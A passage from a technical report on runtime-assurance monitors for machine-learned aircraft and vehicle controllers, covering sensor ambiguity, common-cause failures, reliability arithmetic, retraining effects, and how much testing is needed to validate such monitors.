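| 0 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 89.99% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 49.99% |
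| 0.9 | 9% | 9.99% |
| 0.99 | 0% | 0.99% |

A hundredfold reduction in the accepted risk raises each minimum by less than one percentage point. The quality of the observations matters much more. With a distinguishability of 0.1, the designers can build a monitor that rarely misses the cart or one that rarely stops for the puddle, but not one that does both.

The 89% applies only to this puddle in this light. If such a puddle appears on one approach in 1,000, it adds about one needless stop per 1,000 approaches, which an operator could easily accept. The theorem therefore does not show that camera-based monitors are useless. But when an ambiguous case is rare, a good average score can hide the fact that the monitor nearly always gets it wrong.

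The monitor can sometimes collect more observations before it decides. For one simple kind of sensor, with random noise that is independent each time, Wan and colleagues give an upper limit:

distinguishability ≤ (√n / 2) × s

Here n is the number of readings and s is the largest difference in any reading's average between the two situations, in standard deviations of the noise. If s is 0.1, a single reading gives a distinguishability of at most 0.05. Reaching 0.98 would take at least 385 readings, or about 13 seconds at thirty frames a second. An aircraft moving at 10 metres per second would cover 128 metres in that time. If every reading has the same average in both situations, s is zero and waiting does not help. Successive frames through the same dirty lens are also not independent, so the real wait could be much longer.

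### Better sensors, wider margins and narrower conditions

Wan and colleagues stress that a system can still be safe when its sensors leave some doubt. Designers can rule out the ambiguous danger in advance, allow only actions that are safe in both of the situations the sensors cannot tell apart, or hand control to the fallback. They can also add sensors that make the situations easier to distinguish. Each of these measures has drawbacks.

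Using different kinds of sensors can help a great deal. A laser scanner measures distances, so it could distinguish a flat puddle from a metre-high cart without recognising either. The monitor could then follow a rule to stop for anything above a certain height, which is much closer to a measurable limit. But the scanner may also respond to spray or blowing rubbish, and the laser sensors on the robotaxi in San Francisco detected only part of a pedestrian just before the impact.

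The designers must also decide what to do when the sensors disagree. Suppose the camera and the scanner each miss one cart in 100 and each raise a false alarm on one approach in 100, and their errors are independent. If either alarm stops the aircraft, the misses fall to one in 10,000 but the false alarms rise to about 2 in 100. If both must agree, the misses rise to about 2 in 100 and the false alarms fall to one in 10,000. Fog could affect both sensors at once, which would make the benefit smaller. The engineers also have to assure the extra sensor and the logic that combines the two, which is the kind of logic that failed on flight 72.

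Wider margins compensate for sensor errors of a known size. If the position could be wrong by 10 metres instead of 3, the trigger distance at 10 metres per second would grow from 27 metres to 34. The monitor would stop the aircraft earlier, but the aircraft would still be safe.

Designers need to set such a margin for all the measurements together. Wan and colleagues give the example of 13 quantities, each with a range that contains the true value 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 13 ranges are correct only 51% of the time. If the errors are normally distributed, each range must extend 2.89 standard deviations either way, instead of 1.96, to get 95% for the whole set without assuming independence. A position margin of 3 metres would grow to about 4.4 metres.

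A margin does not help if the error has no reasonable limit. The false reading on flight 72 was 48 degrees too high, and stall protection with a margin that large would never prevent a stall. A monitor also cannot start braking earlier for a cart it has not detected.

Driving slowly is often better because the aircraft can continue for longer while remaining safe in both situations. At 3 metres per second, it needs about 6 metres to stop, with the same allowances for delay and error. It can therefore approach the dark patch until the sensors identify it, provided that they can do so from more than 6 metres away. But taxiing a kilometre at that speed would take five and a half minutes, instead of less than two.

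Restricting the operating conditions can remove the need to detect a hazard. If the airport closes the taxiway to vehicles and people while the aircraft is moving, the monitor may no longer need to look for carts. The operator gives up some flexibility, and someone has to show that the closure works, because the safety argument would fail if a driver ignored a barrier and entered the taxiway.

Checking that the conditions hold can also be hard. Dario and colleagues studied a runway detector meant for clear daylight with the whole runway visible. Their rule-based monitor checks only the aircraft's position and attitude, because the images came without weather data. When they added artificial fog to the images, those measurements stayed the same, so the monitor could not detect the fog. A visibility sensor at the airport might solve this for a landing aircraft. Checking that nothing blocks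 the view of the runway is harder, because it requires interpreting the scene, which may take another vision system.

The surveyed boundary avoids most of these difficulties. For the cart, the designers have to close the taxiway, find a sensor that can measure the obstacle reliably, or provide evidence about a network that recognises it. The last option requires that evidence whether the network is in the controller or the monitor.

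## Whether the guarantee holds whatever the learned component does

Even a monitor that measures the danger directly will sometimes miss it, and how often this leads to harm depends on how often the learned component creates the danger. Only some monitors allow developers to use an unreliable component, or to retrain or replace it later, without changing the safety case, though supporters of RTA make this claim without that limit.

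### Multiplying demands by misses

A demand is an occasion on which the learned component would cause harm unless the monitor intervened. A missed detection is a demand to which the monitor does not respond in time. Together they give the rate of harm:

rate of harm = demands per hour × probability of missing a demand

Suppose the taxi network creates one demand every 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one demand in 1,000. If the misses are independent of what caused the demands, harm occurs once every million hours (10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour).

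This calculation greatly reduces the testing needed. Supporting an accident rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 million hours of operation without an accident. Supporting the two factors separately takes about 3,000 hours without a demand and 3,000 simulated demands without a miss.

But the simulated demands have to resemble the ones that occur in service. Suppose the network uses satellite position as well as its camera, and 5% of demands arise because interference shifts the reported position. The monitor receives the same false position and misses all of these demands, which therefore cause harm at a rate of 5% × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ an hour. The other 95% add about 10⁻⁶, so the total is about fifty times the original figure. A monitor that was ten times better at catching the other demands would reduce the total by less than 2%.

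Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one event defeats two parts that the calculation treats as separate.

If the developers supply no evidence about the network, a regulator has to assume the worst case, in which the monitor has to intervene on every approach to the line. With four approaches an hour and a ceiling of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the monitor could fail on no more than one approach in 4 billion, which no practical amount of testing could show.

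Even if the monitor is flawless, the brakes can fail, and at the failure rate used earlier they do so during about one in 90 million stops. If the network needs four stops an hour, the aircraft will cross the line because of brake failure about 4 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, some 40 times the ceiling. If it needs one stop in 1,000 hours, the figure falls to about 10⁻¹¹. Unless the designers add a second, independent braking channel, they need to know roughly how often the network will rely on the brakes.

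### A monitor that may be perfect

Two complex systems tend to fail on the same demands, even when separate teams build them, because some demands are hard for any system. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each of two systems fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on none of the others. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000. If their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail on 1% × 10% × 10%, or one demand in 10,000, whereas multiplying their overall failure rates would give one in a million.

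Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed that the probabilities for two systems can be multiplied if one system is simple enough that it may contain no relevant mistakes. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim it was free of errors. The backup is hard-wired and far simpler.

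They call a system "perfect" if it would never suffer a critical failure, however long it ran. Assessors cannot be certain that the backup is perfect, but they can estimate the probability that it is not. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The reactor is in danger only if the main system fails on a demand and the backup is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does.
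3. The backup either contains a mistake or does not, and this is equally true on every demand. Learning that it contains one therefore gives no information about whether the main system will fail on this particular demand.
4. The probability that both systems fail is therefore at most the main system's failure probability times the probability that the backup is imperfect.

Assessors do not have to assume that the two systems fail independently, because they multiply the main system's probability of failure by the probability that the backup contains any critical mistake, rather than by the share of demands that the backup misses.

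For an aircraft system with a monitor, the result becomes

rate of harm ≤ M + F × P

where F is the failure rate of the monitored component, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of harm from anything the two share, such as a sensor. In the taxi example, with F and P both at 10⁻³, the second term is 10⁻⁶ an hour. The satellite interference belongs in M, where it adds 5 × 10⁻⁵ and dominates the total.

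The formula still includes the learned component's failure rate. If P is 10⁻³ and nothing is shared, the network must fail no more than once in a million hours to meet a ceiling of 10⁻⁹ an hour. Littlewood and Rushby think their result could support the rule in the aviation guidelines that lets a level A monitor accompany a level C component. That rule also calls for evidence about both.

If P is one in 1,000, there is a 99.9% chance that the monitor always works and a 0.1% chance that it has a mistake, in which case it might never help. The product averages over these possibilities. Because every aircraft in the fleet carries the same monitor, a regulator who accepts the product also accepts a small chance that the whole fleet will come to harm at up to the network's own failure rate.

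Littlewood and Rushby consider it credible that a highly assured backup has a probability of imperfection, P, between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴. The evidence would include a formal specification, a proof that the software meets it, and testing without failure, since any failure would show that the software is imperfect.

Shared causes of failure are harder to reduce. In one example, a shutdown system has a failure probability of 10⁻³ for the main system, 10⁻² for the backup and 10⁻⁵ for shared causes, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. If engineers improved both systems to 10⁻⁴, the product of their failure probabilities would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. British nuclear regulators recommend 10⁻⁵ as the lowest figure anyone should claim for shared causes.

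Assessors' beliefs about the two systems can also be linked. If they see the main system fail in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust the backup less. One way to deal with this is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. Assessors who are 95% sure that the main system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 90% sure that the backup has less than one chance in 10,000 of being imperfect, can be at least 85% sure that the product of the two probabilities is below 10⁻⁸. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues returned to this dependence between beliefs, which the original proof had left open, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

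### Perfect checks of the wrong thing

At best, a monitor checks its rule perfectly, but the rule may be a poor sign of danger. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had flagged a data connection as faulty because it was delivering roll rates above 40 degrees per second, which the designers considered implausible. The roll rates were real, but the monitor correctly followed its rule and reset the connection while the pilots needed their displays.

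The monitor alone causes needless interventions of this kind, so a low failure rate in the network does not limit them. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that if a needless intervention is dangerous, the monitor needs a much stronger claim of perfection, perhaps that its chance of a mistake is one in a million.

Trying to prevent false alarms can cause a system and its monitor to fail together. On 8 February 2005, two engines stopped on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that should have moved the fuel could not send its commands. A separate device also measured the fuel level, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, probably because the computers could measure the level more accurately. Because the faulty computer was wrongly treated as healthy, both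 the main system and the monitor were disabled. Monitoring how the fuel was distributed between the tanks would have given an earlier warning.

How well a rule matches the danger varies from one occasion to the next, so Littlewood and Rushby say engineers should measure it as a reliability, not as a probability of perfection. The rule "Stop before this surveyed position" matches the danger at the runway almost exactly, provided that the position is right. A rule for recognising a baggage cart in a camera image matches its danger much less closely. Engineers cannot use the simple product for a monitor that relies on such a rule, because its misses may well coincide with the network's.

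### How further training changed a monitor's success rate

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested whether developers can measure a monitor's success rate once and keep using that figure as the learned component improves. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car by reinforcement learning and saved five versions at successive stages of training. The monitor, which was the same for all five, used conventional software to detect obstacles with a laser scanner that the network did not use. It braked if the car was too close to an obstacle to stop normally.

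The tests covered 2,400 scenarios for each version, combining 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four random variations. The researchers first let the network drive without the monitor and recorded its actions. They then replayed each run and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so it could prevent crashes but never cause them.

These are the results with twice the normal number of vehicles.

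| Version of the network | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

On its own, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2. With the monitor, it crashed 18% more often.

A lower success rate for the monitor does not by itself make a vehicle more dangerous. If training had removed only crashes that the monitor was already preventing, the success rate would have fallen but the remaining crashes would have been just as frequent. Here, the trained network caused fewer of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, down from about 0.52 to 0.31 per kilometre, but slightly more of those it could not prevent, up from 0.17 to 0.20.

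Averaged over all four traffic levels, the monitored car crashed 0.154 times per kilometre with version 2 and 0.174 times with version 5. Developers who combined version 5's own crash rate with the success rate measured for version 2 would have predicted 0.107 for version 5, which is 39% too low.

The success rate fell at every traffic level. The rise in crashes was much smaller in normal traffic, at about 4%, and could be partly chance. The car was also extremely unsafe, since even the best version crashed every few kilometres without the monitor. The researchers trained only one series of networks. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, and do not claim to know how common it is. A safety case therefore cannot simply assume that the effect is absent.

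The effect is less of a concern for the runway boundary, because the monitor compares a position with a map and catches a demand regardless of why the network failed to stop. A new version of the network could still change the success rate indirectly. For instance, if it more often chose a route beside a terminal that blocks satellite signals, more of its demands would arise where the position is unreliable.

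### Certifying every permitted action at once

The success rate can also depend on how many proposals the learned component makes. Many planners suggest several actions, or try again when the monitor rejects one. Suppose a cart is blocking the taxiway, and the network proposes one path after another, all of which would hit the cart. A statistical monitor tests each path separately and wrongly accepts an unsafe one 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95ⁿ after n tries:

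| Unsafe proposals | Chance of accepting at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

Wan and colleagues use this example to show that when a monitor has a 5% error rate per proposal, repeated proposals can raise the system's error rate above 5%, even if the network isn't choosing paths to defeat the monitor. The increase depends on how the errors are related. If the monitor makes the same error on every path, the risk stays at 5%. In the worst case, it reaches 50% after ten proposals and 100% after twenty. A developer could therefore raise the risk without changing the monitor, by replacing a planner that proposes one path with one that proposes fifty.

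The solution is to work out the whole set of permitted actions without relying on the network's proposals. The barrier filter for the taxiing aircraft already does this by setting a maximum acceleration and letting the network choose any value up to that limit. If the limit is correct, every permitted choice is safe, however many requests the network makes.

Wan and colleagues prove that a safety guarantee is independent of the learned component if and only if the permitted set contains only safe actions. No component can get an unsafe action through such a set, but if a set contains even one unsafe action, the worst possible component will choose it. The worst-case chance of carrying out an unsafe proposal therefore equals the chance that the set contains an unsafe action.

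Over a whole trip, the chance of harm is at most the sum of three parts:

- the chance that the true state, such as the aircraft's position, ever falls outside the range that the monitor has estimated
- the chance that the monitor makes an error when it works out the permitted set from that range, which is zero if it uses a correct, fixed calculation
- the risk that remains in the design-time proof, including the proof that the fallback works

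The first part has to cover the whole trip. If the monitor checks ten times a second and has a one-in-a-billion risk of error at each check, the risks can add up to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour.

The learned component does not appear in this sum. It appears in Littlewood and Rushby's formula because they average over the failures that a component actually produces, whereas Wan and colleagues assume the most damaging component possible. A developer who can prove the worst-case bound needs no estimate of the network's failure rate, but that bound is much harder to achieve. Wan and colleagues' theorem on similar observations implies that it may be impossible for a monitor that has to tell a cart from a puddle with a poor camera.

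The result also holds only if the learned component has no other route to the controls. If the network can send even an occasional command directly to the brakes or engines, the monitor does not protect against that command. The monitor must also not relax its limits based on the network's output. For example, if a rule skips the check when the network reports high confidence, an overconfident network would bypass the check every time. The network's output can safely narrow the permitted set.

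The fallback must work to the extent that the design-time proof claims whenever the monitor triggers it. In the taxi example, a poor network could cause this on every approach, so the proof has to account for brake wear and random brake failures.

Developers could most easily overlook the condition that the estimated range must remain valid for every possible learned component. Suppose they collect data while one version of the network steers the aircraft gently during taxiing, and find that the wheel sensors put the position within 3 metres of the truth 99.99% of the time. A new version that turns sharply might make the wheels slip more often, and the figure would no longer apply. Wan and colleagues warn that calibrating the range on one version's behaviour does not give a guarantee for all versions. A range that follows from hard limits on the sensors' errors does not have this problem.

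The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments. It also considers only a single monitor on a single route to the controls, so a design with separate monitors for steering and braking would need further analysis.

### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

A monitor that uses none of the learned component's outputs is easier to defend, but it may intervene too often. For example, a car's monitor might reliably detect an obstacle without determining whether it is in the car's lane, and so brake for a vehicle parked beside the road. Synergistic Simplex, a design by Bansal and colleagues, lets the monitor use some learned outputs to avoid this.

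Its monitor detects obstacles with a laser scanner and conventional software. Geometry guarantees that it will detect any obstacle above a certain height, which increases with distance. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. The monitor then uses a learned lane detector to decide how to respond. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away.

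The rule for which outputs the monitor may use depends on how information flows between the components:

| Learned output | May the monitor use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One with no path to or from the learned obstacle detector, such as the lane position | Yes | A fault in the obstacle detector cannot reach the monitor through it |
| One that feeds the obstacle detector, such as processed images | No | A single fault could mislead the detector and the monitor together |
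| One that the obstacle detector feeds, such as the planned path | Not covered | It would create a loop, which the proof does not allow |

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination of system and situation. They made the learned driver fail to detect a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the learned driver on its own crashed in every run, while the new design and its predecessor never crashed. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no system crashed, but the predecessor finished the route in only one run because it kept making emergency stops, while the new design finished in seven runs. The successful runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned driver on its own.

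A separate experiment in a second simulator tested the other half of the design, in which the monitor sends the violated limits back to the planner. The car finished 29 of 39 runs. Giving the planner a second attempt does not raise the risk the way repeating a statistical test does, because the safety proof assumes the monitor never approves an unsafe action.

The results show that a little information about lanes can prevent many needless stops. The safety guarantee applies only if the sensors work, obstacles are stationary or at least not approaching, and the learned lane detector is correct. Bansal and colleagues defend the last condition by comparing the lane detector to the brakes, since a car that cannot find its lane is dangerous anyway. The comparison is a reasonable description of what the proof covers, but engineers have ordinary evidence that brakes work, whereas for the lane detector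 they would need evidence about a neural network.

The two detectors may also fail together. In the test system, the lane and obstacle outputs come from the same large network and the same sensors. They count as independent under the design's rule because neither feeds the other, but fog or a bad round of training could affect both. Bansal and colleagues calculate the risk when both fail. Suppose a lane fault alone leads to an unsafe action 20% of the time, an undetected obstacle does so 90% of the time, and a lane fault misleads the monitor 50% of the time. The chance of an unsafe action when both detectors fail is then 92% with no monitor, 20% with a monitor that doesn't use the lane detector, and 56% with one that does. They describe the extra risk as marginal, but with these illustrative numbers it is large.

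For the taxiing aircraft, a learned detector of the taxiway's edge could similarly help the monitor ignore carts parked on the grass. The aircraft would stop less often, but the developers would have to include the detector in the safety case and check it again every time they retrained it.

### Frequent updates on the X-62A

The US Air Force has used protective limits to change learned pilots quickly. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the Air Force Test Pilot School's X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, made 21 test flights for a DARPA programme between December 2022 and September 2023, and engineers sometimes uploaded new AI software in flight. The flights included dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

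Edwards Air Force Base, where the aircraft flies, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over those flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory says the design of the aircraft's safety trip system let the team fly an AI pilot, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without running into airworthiness or safety problems.

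In April 2026 the school ran two more test programmes, HAVE HEAT and HAVE HOLIDAYS, which Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes as accelerated. In HAVE HEAT, AI software used an infrared sensor to intercept other aircraft 27 times over eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). HAVE HOLIDAYS is more relevant to replacing a learned component. According to a photo caption from Tinker Air Force Base, engineers installed a third-party autonomous agent and tested improved safety rules that keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user. *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, gives the development time as three months.

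These flights are good evidence that engineers can update and replace learned pilots quickly in a test programme, but weak evidence for a certified aircraft that carries cargo or passengers. The X-62A also had safety pilots as a safeguard, although AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that they never had to take over during the first 21 flights. If each flight lasted an hour and a half, the total is about 30 hours, which supports a rate below about one takeover in ten hours. The software also changed between flights, so the hours do not all count towards the same version. The flights were meant to show that the Air Force could test AI pilots safely. A monitor is useful for that, but this use does not require anyone to trust the AI pilot afterwards.

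### Which updates reopen the safety case

For the taxiing aircraft, the effect of a change depends on what the argument about the runway boundary relies on.

| Change | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain or replace the network, and the argument holds for every command it could give | Intact, if the position error and the number of stops stay within the limits assumed in the proof |
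| Developers retrain the network, and the argument uses a demand rate or success rate measured with the old version | Reopened, and they must test the new network and the monitor together |
| The new planner makes more proposals | Intact if the monitor certifies the whole permitted set, reopened if it tests proposals one at a time by a statistical method |
| Developers retrain a network whose output the monitor uses | Reopened |
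| The network gains a new connection to the controls | Reopened until they show that it cannot bypass the monitor |
| The aircraft taxis faster, or on a new surface or at a new airport | Reopened, because the RTA coverage may not include the new conditions |
| Developers change the monitor, its sensors, the map or the brakes | Reopened |

The first row describes the case that supporters of RTA have in mind, and it is achievable for the boundary. The monitor has its own position source and map, the braking calculation covers any command, and the developers can set a limit on how often the network may trigger a stop. If a new version exceeds that limit, the operator can withdraw it without finding out what went wrong inside the network.

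Even there, the argument holds only for the danger that the monitor covers. Retraining could increase the risk of an unmonitored danger, such as a wrong turn near ground crew, so the developers would have to reassess that danger after every update.

Under the aviation rule that keeps the network at level C, developers who retrain the network have to renew at least part of its level C evidence, even if the monitor has not changed, because the existing evidence describes the old network. They can avoid this only if the regulator accepts the monitor in place of evidence about the network, as European rules seem to allow for a drone over nearly empty land.

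## What validation must show before evidence is reduced

A regulator who accepts less evidence about the taxi network relies instead on the limits, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. The developers must therefore show that these work in all the conditions where the aircraft may operate.

| What developers must show | Main methods | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| The limits are correct and cover every hazard | Hazard analysis, accident records, supervised trials | Someone finds a dangerous state that no limit excludes |
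| RTA coverage includes the whole permitted scope | Analysis of each operating condition, with tests | The aircraft can enter a condition where the monitor or the recovery function is unproven |
| The response always comes in time | Worst-case timing analysis, fault injection on a busy computer | Any response slower than the trigger threshold allows |
| The monitor misses few enough demands | Simulation on a large scale, checked against real tests | More misses, or fewer demands, than the claimed rate permits |
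| Needless interventions do little enough harm | Operating records, deliberate false triggers | Their rate times their chance of harm exceeds the ceiling for the hazard |
| Recovery succeeds from every trigger state | Proof, with vehicle or flight tests at the extremes | One trigger state from which the aircraft crosses the outer limit |
| Switching and return of control are correct | Exhaustive checks of the logic, fault injection | Two sources of commands at once, none at all, chattering, or a return with too little margin |
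| Corrupted inputs cannot disable the monitor | Security analysis, injection of false data | A false reading that keeps the monitor from acting |

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault, such as a frozen sensor or a delayed message, to see how the system responds.

### Limits, timing and recovery

No method can prove that a list of hazards is complete. Developers can only search hard for unlisted hazards, including in supervised trials. If 3,000 hours of varied trials reveal no new kind of hazard, such hazards probably appear less than once in 1,000 hours. That limit is useful but far from once in a billion hours, so the regulator still has to judge how thorough the hazard analysis was.

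A low intervention rate doesn't show that a monitor's limits are right. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tests monitors whose false alarm rate is guaranteed not to exceed a ceiling if the learned safety function they check is valid. In one setting the ceiling was 13.6%, and the highest alarm rates for the two designs were 11.4% and 3.5%. Rates below the ceiling don't establish that the function is valid. Similarly, if a surveying error put the monitor's hold line 50 metres too far along the taxiway, the monitor would raise no alarm when the aircraft crossed the real line.

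Tests should also include conditions that change partway through a trip, because a ban on taxiing on ice does not help if the aircraft reaches an icy patch before anyone knows about it.

Timing evidence should include the slowest response, which an average can hide. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a Simplex design for a vehicle that chooses a command every 50 milliseconds. The safety calculation took 0.0281 milliseconds on average, but the slowest one observed took 4.13 milliseconds, almost 150 times as long. That fits easily within the 50 milliseconds, but the slowest run in a test may not be the slowest possible, and the paper calls for further investigation of the difference.

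Percentiles do not establish a worst-case execution time. Kaczmarek's *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications* reports that a safety supervisor for a simulated lunar rover finished within 0.48 milliseconds in 99% of cycles. With a cycle every 2 milliseconds, about five cycles a second take longer, and the percentile does not show how much longer. Developers need an upper limit on execution time from an analysis of the code and the processor.

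The calculation is only part of the delay. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, points out that a monitor that needs several readings to calculate the system's state calculates the state at the time of the first reading. If the taxi monitor needed five readings at ten a second, its position estimate would be 0.4 seconds old. That is all the delay the 27-metre trigger distance allows for, and the brakes would not yet have received a command.

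Recovery has to succeed from every state in which the monitor might trigger it, even under the worst combination of conditions. Once the aircraft has used up the allowances for delay and position error, exactly 20 of the 27 metres remain for braking. On a taxiway that slopes down by 1%, gravity reduces the braking from 2.5 to about 2.4 metres per second squared, so the aircraft needs 20.8 metres to stop and ends up 0.8 metres past the line. Testing on a level taxiway would miss this, and so would testing on the slope with an accurate position reading and fast brakes.

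Braking is fairly easy to test because more speed, a steeper downhill slope or worse grip always lengthens the stop, so developers can test the worst values of all three together. For an aircraft pulling out of a dive, the worst combination of conditions may lie between the extremes. Developers then need a proof or a calculation of reachable states to cover the gaps between test points.

An alarm can also come after recovery has become impossible. *RESCUE* (2026) examined monitors for robots whose learned controllers turn images and instructions into movements. In one test condition, each monitor raised its alarm too late for recovery in more than half of the relevant runs. Many runs became unrecoverable early, so the monitors were not necessarily slow. In some of the tests, an alarm at a random moment would have come too late in about 73% of recoverable failures. In the safety case, a late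 alarm still counts as a missed detection.

Switching logic is usually small enough to check completely. Kaczmarek's supervisor has five states and 12 transitions. An exhaustive check confirmed that it always reaches a safe state, and once it takes over, it holds that state for at least two seconds or until the rover is stable. The rules that trigger the supervisor were each tested on more than 10,000 artificial states, which is weaker evidence because a sample can miss a state where a rule fails. Neither check covers a switch that physically sticks, so developers also need to inject hardware faults during the handover.

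### How many demands a test needs

If a monitor misses a share p of demands, the chance that it gets through n independent demands without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest miss rate that the test leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. One miss during the test raises the 3 to about 4.7. The table's last column assumes that a team can set up a real demand on a closed taxiway every five minutes, day and night.

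| Miss rate to support | Demands needed with no misses | Demands needed with one miss | Track time with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 470 | 25 hours |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,700 | 250 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 470,000 | 25,000 hours |

A determined team could reach 10⁻³ by testing on a real taxiway. Reaching 10⁻⁵ would take almost three years of nonstop testing, so in practice the team would have to use simulation. If each simulated approach lasts ten seconds, one computer running in real time could complete 300,000 in about five weeks.

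Teams can easily overstate these numbers. A thousand copies of the same approach with slightly different lighting are not a thousand independent demands. If the team repairs the monitor after a miss, it has a new monitor and should start counting again, unless it can show that the repair affects nothing else. A test can also be large overall but include too few demands of a particular kind. If 5% of demands involve interference with satellite navigation, a test of 3,000 demands includes only about 150 with interference. Even if the monitor misses none of those, its miss rate under interference could be as high as 2%.

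One robot monitor in *RESCUE* was tuned to raise false alarms in 5% of successful validation runs, but it raised them in 26.5% of successful test runs. All 262 failed test runs also reached the time limit, so a monitor could score well just by flagging long runs. A test set for the taxi monitor could have a similar flaw if, for example, every simulated demand began at the same distance from the line.

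### Why simulated demands need their own validation

The 3/n rule covers only the demands in the test. It applies to real operation only if the simulator produces the same mixture of demands, sensor errors and vehicle behaviour. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, the Simplex design stayed safe in simulation, but the physical vehicle behaved in ways the model left out, and the researchers had to add safety margins.

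*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives a bound that puts a price on this difference. In simplified form:

chance of a miss ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + distance

Here δ is the designers' target miss rate, n is the number of examples they used to tune the monitor, and the distance measures how much the faults in those examples differ from the faults in service. Like the distinguishability of the puddle and the cart, the distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for nothing in common.

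Suppose the designers aim for a miss rate of 0.1% and use 3,000 simulated examples, and their simulator differs from reality by 5% on this measure. The bound is then 0.1% + 0.03% + 5%, or about 5.1%. Running a hundred times as many simulations would barely change the bound.

Developers therefore have to compare the simulator with real measurements, and the number of real measurements limits what they can claim. If 100 real stops all fall within the range that the simulator predicts, up to 3% of real stops could still fall outside it. In the worst case, the monitor acts too late in all of those stops. A few days of track testing are not enough on their own to justify inferring a miss rate of 10⁻⁵ from 300,000 simulated successes.

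Developers do not have to match reality exactly if they make the simulator deliberately pessimistic. They can simulate brakes weaker than any that passed inspection and position errors larger than the receiver can produce, and then show only that real conditions are never worse than the simulated ones. This works well for braking and position errors, because physical limits or inspections can support the claim, but it works badly for camera images, because nobody can say which picture of a baggage cart is the worst one.

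### The cost of needless interventions

An overcautious monitor also creates risk. Suppose it takes over needlessly once every 100 hours, and each takeover has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident, perhaps because a vehicle behind fails to stop:

10⁻² per hour × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour

If such an accident would be catastrophic, this is 1,000 times the ceiling. The developers could reduce needless takeovers to one in 100,000 hours, make each takeover 1,000 times less dangerous, or do some of both. For the taxiing aircraft, it is probably easier to make each takeover less dangerous, for example by having the airport keep other vehicles well behind the aircraft.

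The 1 in 10,000 chance that a needless takeover causes an accident also needs evidence. Demonstrating it in service would take 30,000 needless takeovers without an accident, or 3 million hours of operation. Developers can instead deliberately trigger needless takeovers at the worst moments, such as in a turn, on a wet surface or with a tug close behind. They can use hazard analysis to estimate how often those situations arise.

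By this calculation, a monitor can make an aircraft less safe when the learned component is already very good. A monitor that prevents nearly all of a network's accidents but adds 10⁻⁶ accidents an hour through false alarms is clearly worthwhile if the network alone would cause an accident once in 1,000 hours. If the network would cause one only once in 10 million hours, the same monitor makes the aircraft about ten times more dangerous. Developers therefore need to revisit the false-alarm rate as the network improves, even if the monitor still catches every real demand.

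A low false-alarm rate is also not enough by itself. *RESCUE* estimated that acting on the alarms of a different monitor, which had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, would do more harm than good.

### Kaczmarek's model of an imperfect monitor

Misses, false alarms and delays all contribute to the same risk, so it makes sense to calculate their effects together. Al-Eryani describes a second paper by Kaczmarek (*Neurocomputing*, 2026) that does this. Kaczmarek treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor whose miss rate, false-alarm rate and distribution of delays have been measured, and derives an upper limit on the probability of failure over a set period.

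A simpler bound with the same ingredients shows how the parts combine. Over T hours,

chance of harm ≤ T × [D × (m + l) + N × h]

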